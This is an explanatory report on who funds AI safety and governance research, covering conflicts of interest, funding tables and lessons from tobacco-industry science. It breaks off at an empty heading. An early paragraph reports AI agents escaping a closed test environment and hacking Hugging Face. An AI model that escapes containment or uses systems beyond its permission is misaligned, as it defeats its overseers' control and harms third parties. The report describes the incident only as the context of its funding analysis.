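# Whose interests does industry-linked funding of AI safety research serve?

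## What is the dispute about?

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and keep them from causing serious harm. Much of its funding comes from AI companies, their investors and staff, or foundations whose wealth depends on those companies. Critics suspect that this funding mainly serves the people who provide it. Defenders answer that somebody has to pay for the research, and that making AI safe is good no matter who funds it.

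A 2026 case shows how AI companies and safety researchers can be connected. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant in that title came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

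Most of Coefficient's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, and the couple work closely with Coefficient, which they co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz was also one of the earliest investors in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and was a nonvoting observer on its board. On 19 November 2026, as Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the New York Times reported that his investment was likely worth billions. Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes the article at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

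Redwood, a nonprofit funded largely from one investor's fortune, examined an accident at a competitor of the company he had invested in, at the competitor's invitation. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expects Coefficient to be one of two main channels for gifts from people who become rich when Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Redwood's later grants could then come from shares in the companies whose models it studies.

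Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", that governments move too slowly to do the job, and that nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves. TNW is more pessimistic about this dependence on philanthropy, arguing that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking on AI companies will fall too, perhaps just when the checking matters most. Other people worry more that investigators with such a patron might go easy on Anthropic or hard on OpenAI. Neither article reports any sign that they did, but outsiders have little means of finding out, which is a large part of the dispute.

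### The terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are *frontier AI companies*, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. Coefficient is an *industry-adjacent funder*, meaning one that is not an AI company but holds shares in one, owes its wealth to one, or is run by people with close ties to one. Coefficient has strong personal ties as well as financial ones. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported, and now works at Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. A clearer example is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds safety work and owns a large stake in OpenAI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Most of the big donors may be industry-adjacent. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor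 to safety work, have a great deal to gain or lose from AI.

These funders pay for AI safety research, in the sense already given, and for *AI governance research*, which studies the laws, institutions and company rules that should apply to AI. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists promising research questions, including whether developers can train a model to get better at defending computer systems but hardly any better at attacking them. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced governance research grants to 14 projects at outside organisations, which are to test, challenge and build on policy ideas that OpenAI had proposed in April 2026.

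Two further terms describe what the research is for. *Content safety* means stopping an AI system from producing illegal or harmful text, images or video, for example by filtering out requests for sexual images of children. *Governability* is the degree to which a company or an authority can direct, restrict and correct what an AI system does. Thinking Machines Lab can correct a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall its Inkling model, which anyone can download, so Inkling is much less governable.

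The last two terms name what critics fear. A *conflict of interest* exists when a second interest, such as money, could bias someone's professional judgment, whether or not it does. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the OpenAI company, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' website, so the same people must put the charity's mission first in one role and answer to investors in the other. *Regulatory capture* occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who owns a stake in Anthropic, warns of this outcome in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026), saying that safety rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could leave a few firms in control of the market and of public policy.

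### Three questions that people run together

People who say industry money "corrupts" safety research may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that money biases findings, so that a researcher with a grant from an AI company who tests that company's model judges it more favorably than a researcher without the grant would. Comparing the results of funded and unfunded studies of the same thing is a way to check this.

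They may mean that funders choose which questions get studied, which is called *agenda-setting*. This can happen even when every published result is correct, so checking papers for errors would not reveal it. The classic example is the tobacco industry, whose conduct *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares with that of large technology companies. American cigarette makers funded the Council for Tobacco Research, which claimed in 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on independent research and to have produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of that science was good, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive.

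In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, the philosophers of science O'Connor and Callender add examples in which nobody needs to turn anything down. A social media company can pay for research on how users spread misinformation and leave it to others to study the role of platforms. A soda company can pay for research on exercise. Each study may be honest and useful, but the field as a whole still drifts toward the sponsor's preferred explanation.

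Or they may mean that somebody can put the resulting tools and rules to other uses. A method that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably works for whoever writes the instructions, and a filter that can recognise one forbidden topic can usually be trained to recognise another. This worry depends on who controls the system afterwards and what limits them, and has little to do with the quality of the research or who paid for it. It would be just as strong if a public university had developed the method with taxpayers' money and published every detail.

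Any combination of answers is possible. Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation could be entirely accurate even if Coefficient's giving as a whole neglects some risk that doesn't interest its donors. A biased study might also lead to a tool that nobody can misuse.

### The main positions

One camp holds that safety research is largely a cover for commercial power. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that technology companies began to spend heavily on AI ethics as public opinion turned against them, much as the tobacco companies had done in the 1950s. They argue that such funding helps a company look responsible, find friendly academics, sway universities and influence what individual scientists study. They do not claim to have proved intent. The tobacco companies' intentions came out only when lawsuits uncovered their files, and no comparable files exist for AI.

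People in this camp can want opposite things. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Elmore thinks the safety funders are too gentle with Anthropic, while Lonsdale thinks the rules Anthropic wants are too heavy. Both could be right if a leading company benefits from rules that burden smaller rivals but never stop the leader.

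A second camp thinks "safety" is a cover for political control of speech, and is less concerned with who pays for the research than with who gets to define harm. It expects that once the means exist to control what AI systems tell people, governments and well-connected companies will expand the list of things the systems may not say.

Others think the interests of funder and public largely coincide. A company whose model does something terrible can expect lawsuits, lost customers and hostile laws, so it has its own reasons to want the faults found. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety", in a statement that Matrice Jacobine quotes. The main disagreement is over how far these interests overlap. Transformer reports that Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to take a growing number of safety measures that do not slow them down.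 Companies and the public both have reason to want such measures. But some risks may call for measures that do slow companies down, and a funder with shares in those companies could lose money as a result.

Some people accept the goal but still want checks on the money. O'Connor and Callender, who work in philosophy, particularly the ethics of AI, ask journals to make authors disclose their industry ties. Callender says they want transparency, not a break with industry. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only tells readers that a problem exists, and would end or severely cut back most of the financial relationships. Some organisations already limit what they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Coefficient will by default give the shares from any future investments in AI companies directly to a malaria charity, to keep its policy work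 "credibly independent", as Against Malaria Foundation put it in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The promise does not affect Moskovitz's earlier stake in Anthropic.

The philosopher Victor Kumar objects to the call for disclosure in a comment under the post by O'Connor and Callender. He argues that most work in AI ethics is hostile to AI, and that the wish to please colleagues biases the field against AI more than industry money biases it in favor. Callender replies that sponsored work can do great damage even when it is a minority of the research, because lobbyists use it in hearings and newspapers, and he says this happened with tobacco and climate change. Kumar is surely right that money is not the only source of bias, but one bias does not reliably cancel another. A field could easily end up too harsh on AI in general and too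 soft on the companies that pay for research.

### Why motive does not settle truth

Google once dismissed the work of a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, because Oracle, a company with reason to hurt Google, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla tell the story because it shows Google accepting that a sponsor can warp research. But Oracle's motives could not settle whether the group's charges were true, which depended on what Google had done. The same applies to safety research. Whether Redwood and METR described the Hugging Face breach correctly depends on what happened, not on who paid their salaries.

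A reader who can repeat the work may therefore ignore the motive. But most readers can't retrace six days of work inside OpenAI, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who did it, and the source of the funding is relevant evidence for that decision.

Some invented numbers show how much an evaluator's incentives can matter. Suppose a neutral evaluator calls a safe model safe 90% of the time and wrongly calls an unsafe model safe 20% of the time. A favourable verdict then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 90/20, or 4.5, so a reader who started at 50% should now be about 82% confident. Suppose another evaluator hopes for a further grant and, without lying, gives the company the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. It calls a safe model safe 95% of the time and an unsafe model safe 60% of the time. Its favourable verdict multiplies the odds by less than 1.6, so the same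 reader should be only about 61% confident.

Bad news, by contrast, deserves the same weight from either evaluator in this example. The neutral evaluator calls an unsafe model unsafe 80% of the time and a safe one unsafe 10% of the time. For the lenient evaluator, the figures are 40% and 5%. The lenient evaluator therefore gives half as many warnings, but with both evaluators an unsafe model is eight times as likely as a safe one to receive a warning.

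Real evaluators' error rates are unknown, so readers have to guess at their leniency from what they know about money, friendships and past conduct. The reporting on this subject also has such ties. Transformer, which examined where the Anthropic fortunes might go, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

### What would serve the public interest

If a funder's motives cannot settle whose interests research serves, the research has to be judged by what the public gets from it. In this report, research serves the public interest when its findings are true, it answers questions the public needs answered, and its results are published even if they hurt the funder. Research can meet this standard and still make the funder rich.

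Truth is the easiest of these to define. In practice, it means that a finding holds up when checked by someone who does not share the funder's interest. It is much harder to say which questions the public needs answered, because people disagree about which dangers of AI are the serious ones. Clear failures are easier to identify. The Council for Tobacco Research, for example, promised to study smoking and health but spent most of its money on other things. Publication depends on who can stop it. A researcher who needs the company's permission to publish, or its goodwill to get access next time, is in a weaker position than one who needs neither, even if the company has never refused.

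The Hugging Face case meets this standard fairly well. The public clearly needed to know how the agents got out, and the investigators published a joint account of an episode that embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and it could have refused to let anyone in.

Sometimes outsiders lack the information to apply the standard. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes work on the safety of AI models. According to Manifund, the foundation had not published a list of these grants by 1 November.

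## Who pays for AI safety and governance research?

Manifund, a platform where donors fund AI safety projects in public, keeps a list of the field's main funders. The 1 November 2026 edition lists 13, including Manifund itself. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though many of the figures are best guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total. Its share falls because the other funders' combined giving is expected to grow more than fivefold, while its giving is expected to more than double.

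| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) | Source of the wealth | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Shares in OpenAI | Owns a large stake in OpenAI and has most of its directors in common with the company |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises | Depends on the donor |
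| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | — | Invests for profit in the fields it funds, which include AI |
| Astralis Foundation | — | 100 | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Refuses money from major AI companies and their employees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; from 2026 also Moskovitz | Both invested early in Anthropic |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors | As for SFF |
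| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors | — |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's Google fortune | Eric Schmidt used to run Google, the owner of DeepMind |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient and other donors | Through Coefficient |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | — |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors on its platform | Depends on the donor |
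| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Donations | — |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | | |

A dash means that Manifund gives no figure, source or tie.

### How solid the figures are

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund gets a higher 2025 figure of $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. With the lower figure, Coefficient's share of the 2025 total would be 69% instead of 72%.

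Both sources give a total of about $1 billion for 2026, but this counts commitments, which can cover several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Outsiders can trace only part of this. By November, Coefficient's two public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026. Manifund found three large grants missing: the one to Redwood; $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that works on making AI follow human intentions; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. With these, the visible total is about $527 million, little more than half of what the largest funder in the field expected to commit, with two months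 of the year to go.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. If the foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalising in June, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total rises to 58%. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The SFF figure is more certain because the fund publishes its recommendations. In its main round for 2026, it recommended $63 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its forecast range.

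Manifund's list leaves out the research that AI companies do themselves, for which reliable figures are hard to find. Including it could make Coefficient's share of the total much smaller. If in-house safety research cost $1 billion a year, a number chosen only for illustration, that share would be 35%. The table also omits government spending and most company grants.

Some money is counted twice because funders give to other funders. For example, Coefficient awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety and also makes grants. This double counting hardly affects the total, since leaving out BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would lower the 2026 figure by $23 million, just over 1%.

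A bigger problem is that one donor's money can appear in several rows. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, nearly half of the total, and has promised about $5 million for Lightcone Commons' first round. But not all of Coefficient's money is his. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, out of over $1 billion for all causes. If the same proportion holds for AI in 2026, Moskovitz and Tuna supply about 45% of the money in the table. If all of Coefficient's AI money is theirs, they supply 56%.

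This matters to researchers who seek several funders to protect themselves. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025 from backers that include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A group with that mix of funders can survive the loss of any one of them, but it is less safe if it displeases a donor who backs two of them.

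Few people make the decisions, too. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. According to a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. That is about half of what SFF's main round distributes.

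### What the companies pay for

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic justifies keeping safety research inside the company by saying that such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Critics of industry research make much the same point as an accusation. Research that makes AI agents follow instructions, for example, helps both a business that lets an agent handle its accounts and everyone whose money is in those accounts.

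The two interests diverge when the results are bad. A company gains from methods that make its models more dependable and from evidence that a new model is safe enough to sell. It loses if its researchers find that a finished model should not be released, or that every model built the same way has a fault. Employees usually need their employer's permission to publish such findings.

Companies also pay outsiders, mostly on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in October 2023 they and several philanthropic partners, including Tallinn, started a fund for independent safety research. The fund's size is "$10 million+", according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Coefficient committed about that much every day in August 2026. The fund has made two rounds of grants, with no new grantees in 2026, and Manifund thinks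 it is winding down.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The companies' own association is therefore in charge of money for research that is supposed to be independent of them, including outside tests of their models. This seems to have happened by accident, but it left no outside organisation between the sponsors and the researchers.

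Other companies give goods instead of cash. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Such gifts usually cost the giver less than their list price and get researchers used to the giver's products. NVIDIA would benefit from findings that companies can safely use agents everywhere or that safety takes a lot of computing power, but findings that support a cap on computing power would hurt it.

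Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, is offering $5 million for safety research. Some of that money can pay for time with experts from Mercor's own platform. Small startups may apply unless they sell AI training data, a rule that excludes Mercor's competitors regardless of the quality of their research.

### Foundations built on technology wealth

Moskovitz and Tallinn made their money before the AI boom, but both now have a stake in it. In a post, Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, put Good Ventures' holding in the company at more than $7 billion. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An investor in Anthropic gains when research shows that a careful company can build powerful AI safely, especially if its rivals look careless. Research that supports a halt to development would cost the same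 investor money.

Yet Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches for AI, several of which could cost Anthropic a lot of money. He is also putting at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections between frontier AI companies to look for security failures before a model's release. This is hard to explain as a way of protecting his shares, because an investor who cared only about the share price would have simpler ways to use his money. It remains possible, though, since rules that slow every company down can benefit the leader.

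Foundations also have reputations to protect. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that its early bets on AI safety now "look quite prescient". Research showing that the dangers were exaggerated would damage that record. This gives Coefficient a reason to hope that its warnings prove right, although its main donors would benefit financially if AI proves manageable. Outsiders cannot easily tell which interest is stronger, or whether either affects Coefficient's grants.

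The two motives may not conflict. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies benefit from talk of danger, provided the danger lies in the future. If so, research on distant catastrophes could please a foundation that has long warned of them without harming a company in which its donors hold shares. Research on harm that AI products cause now would be less welcome to the company. This argument depends on how governments respond to future risks, since concern about a catastrophe can also lead to strict laws.

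The OpenAI Foundation is tied more directly to its company, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team. The team covers defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Better vaccines or computer security would make powerful models less dangerous to release without requiring OpenAI to change them. A careful study finding that ChatGPT harms teenagers would fall within the team's remit but would hurt the company. The foundation's list of grants, when published, should show whether it pays for studies that could reach such a result.

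A few funders refuse some of this money. Astralis, which works mainly on AI safety in Asia and Europe, accepts nothing from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. As Manifund describes the policy, it would not exclude an early investor such as Moskovitz, who is neither a company nor an employee. Astralis says no single donor dominates. In August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million for the year and was aiming for about $100 million, or 5% of the total in the table. It would not lose donors over a finding that embarrassed OpenAI or Anthropic, but it exists to reduce the risks of AI and would lose them if research found those risks to be small.

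### The Anthropic fortunes

Much more money may be coming. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. About half of its employees have joined a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says that these pledges and the new fund will together direct roughly 20% of its shares to the "public good". Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the listing valuation.

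Nobody knows how much of this new wealth will go to AI safety research. In a May estimate reported by TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe assumed that donors would pay out 10% of it a year. At that rate the Anthropic pledges would yield $30 billion a year, and 6% of that would equal everything in the table for 2026. These sums depend on the share price, and founders can take decades to fulfil a pledge.

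Anthropic's own fund will hold 5% of the company if shareholders approve. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. After one such rise, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times its original value. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than an independent charity, and Anthropic says it will use none of the shares for lobbying or political donations. It says the fund might, for example, make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. Since safety research stays in-house, the fund may do little for outside researchers.

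The founders' and employees' personal gifts seem more likely to reach them, often through Coefficient, which Smith calls a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But a charity that expects gifts of Anthropic shares has a reason to want their price to hold up. It would gain from research that reassured Anthropic's customers and regulators, and lose from research that led a government to block the company's next model.

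A founder who has pledged to give away 80% of his shares personally keeps only a fifth of any rise in their price, which weakens the ordinary profit motive. But he can also tell himself that every rise means more money for good causes, which may make bad news about the company harder to accept.

### Governments and pooled funds

Governments pay for safety research through their science budgets and their own institutes. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a joint programme called AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Berger said government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He expects some of the experts philanthropists now pay will later work for regulators.

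The British government and AI companies jointly fund the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. Early partners included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and a Canadian government institute. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of that total.

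UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. AISI does not mention any role for the companies in the selection. A researcher in this programme therefore has less reason to worry about displeasing OpenAI than one who applies to OpenAI for a grant, although AISI may hope for another contribution when the money runs out.

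One of the winners, LawZero, could prove awkward for the sponsors. The nonprofit, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose checking component has as little capacity to act on its own as possible. If the design works, it will be an argument against the autonomous agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A single grant proves little about the whole programme, but it shows that company money can fund a competing approach when someone else chooses the recipients.

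Governments have their own interests too. A government that hopes for investment from AI companies gains from results suggesting that it can have both growth and safety, and from methods that make AI systems easier for the state to direct. It benefits less from evidence that it needs costly rules, or that its own use of AI is dangerous. Unlike with a company, voters, courts and opposition parties can demand to see what it paid for.

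### What the critics' totals measure

The largest funding totals come from critics of the field. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She earlier counted more than $1 billion that a small circle of donors had put into studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, Fortune (2025) reported. In her October 2026 map, she adds past grants, transfers between organisations and projected future giving to reach a total of nearly $3 billion.

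The sum of those three doesn't measure actual spending. Coefficient awarded BlueDot $25.6 million, and BlueDot has passed on about $9 million to other people. Adding the two gives nearly $35 million, although at most $25.6 million left Coefficient. Projections can be too low or too high. SFF expected to give between $14 million and $28 million in its 2026 main round and recommended $63 million, while the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems never to have paid it out.

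Nearly $3 billion is believable as a rough measure of the field's size over many years. Manifund's Trace database holds $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, across more than 4,900 grants going back as far as 2007, though it may contain some of the same repeats. The $3 billion figure would be far too high as an estimate of annual funding, since the funders in the table gave less than a fifth of that in 2025. Such totals may include campaigning and publicity as well as research. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is spending that amount on journalism alone.

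Weiss-Blatt is right in her main point that a handful of donors pay for much of this work, and Manifund's figures support it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, went further in November 2025 and cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Funding totals can't show that, because doing so would require knowing what people thought before the money came and what people it never reached think now.

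Some other totals deserve less trust. The New York Post reported a claim by a group called the Bull Moose Project that a network of donors around Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The blog Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's account deceptive. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in total, much of it for global health and farm animals, so $5.9 billion for AI alone would be very hard to believe.

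The people who spread these totals also have interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the attacks on safety organisations because they want AI to stay unregulated, though that motive alone would not make the totals wrong.

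## How can a funder shape research without falsifying it?

A funder who wants a certain answer rarely needs anyone to fake data. Internal documents later showed that the tobacco industry had learned this in the 1950s.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws on research by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to retell how tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking was harmful. In December 1952, Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors at Sloan-Kettering hospital found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. The heads of six tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed to fight science with science. In 1954, when their own researchers had already linked smoking to disease, the companies set up a research committee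 under a prominent geneticist. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

The committee could help the tobacco companies without showing that smoking was safe. It sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the others. It also supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies could use his results to blame cancers on something other than cigarettes. The grants were also good publicity. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that jurors at a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.

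All this caused delay. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) quotes S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

The comparison with AI is limited because tobacco companies had one conclusion to avoid, whereas some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their products, as Hiscott points out. The tobacco history is most useful for questions where a sponsor's preferred answer is obvious, such as whether a chatbot harms teenagers or whether a new model is safe enough to sell.

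### Choosing whom to fund

A funder can shape research without changing any researcher's opinions by funding those who already agree with it. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, and their main example is a medical disaster.

An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so in the 1970s some cardiologists thought that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could also kill, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, whom drug companies funded, measured irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth published prolifically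 and became influential, and his way of measuring success became the default even among researchers without industry money.

In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. Yet Morganroth could honestly say that money had not changed his mind, because he had held the same views before the companies hired him.

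To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers who compare a drug with a 45% success rate to no treatment, which has a 50% success rate. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, and some of their methods happen to make the drug look better than it is. They all revise their beliefs rationally in response to results, and funding has no effect on how they think. The drug company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favors its drug by more than a set margin. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of a remaining researcher, most often one who runs many trials.

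A simple example shows how the bias grows. Suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round, and five use a method that favors the drug. Those five produce 25% of the evidence and train 25% of the newcomers. If the company pays each of them to run 100 extra trials, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials and train the same share of newcomers, almost 44%. Those newcomers then qualify for company money too.

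In the simulations, even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts lowered the odds further. The company had no such influence when all the researchers used the same method. Public money didn't reliably help. When a public agency funded the most productive researchers, it gave more money to those the company had made productive, and the community's conclusions got worse. The agency did better when it ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants. A foundation with no ties to AI companies could make the same mistake by funding the researchers with the most publications.

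Industrial selection requires a field whose researchers use different methods, as they do in AI safety. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued studies of human participants more than their own use of them would suggest. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Another lost a major grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Free computing credits, such as those from Thinking Machines Lab, help researchers who run automated tests far more than those who want to follow a thousand teenagers for a year. A company could therefore shift the field towards automated tests without meaning to. The researchers surveyed mostly blamed a lack of time and money for the shortage of human studies,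 so company funding is at most part of the explanation.

A funder can also withdraw its support. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding for a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Other universities could infer that similar work might lose them funding.

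### Choosing the questions

A company has the most control over research questions when it employs the researchers. Jason Sattizahn told a United States Senate subcommittee that Meta had manipulated research to cover up dangers to its users, including millions of children who use its virtual reality products (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Five other current and former Meta researchers joined his disclosure. Cayce Savage, who had led Meta's research on young people's safety in virtual reality, testified that the company had no interest in putting users' safety first (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025).

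Meta allegedly limited what its researchers could ask and removed some of what they were told. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites guidance that barred them from asking teenagers survey questions that might lead to talk of dieting or body image. It also quotes a whistleblower who said that bullying and grooming of young people in virtual reality went unresearched. In an interview in Germany, a teenage boy told researchers that strangers had sexually propositioned him on Meta's headsets. PBS (2025), citing the Washington Post, reported that, according to Sattizahn, a supervisor ordered the recording deleted and the final report left out the specific allegations.

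Meta spokesperson Dani Lever rejected the charges, telling the Post that the whistleblowers had combined a few examples into a false narrative. She said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025) called Meta's replies to the Post "dishonest, at best" in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*.

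Privacy law might justify deleting a recording of a child, but it would not by itself explain why the report omitted the allegation, which the researchers could have described without identifying anyone. The number of studies also does not refute the complaint about forbidden questions. The Council for Tobacco Research could point to thousands of papers too, and a company could approve 180 studies without letting researchers ask teenagers about grooming in any of them. Settling the matter would require seeing the research plans that Meta turned down as well as those it approved.

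These studies were about headsets, but an AI company has the same power over its employees' research on chatbots. If nobody studies a question, there is no embarrassing result to suppress or leak.

### Controlling data and models

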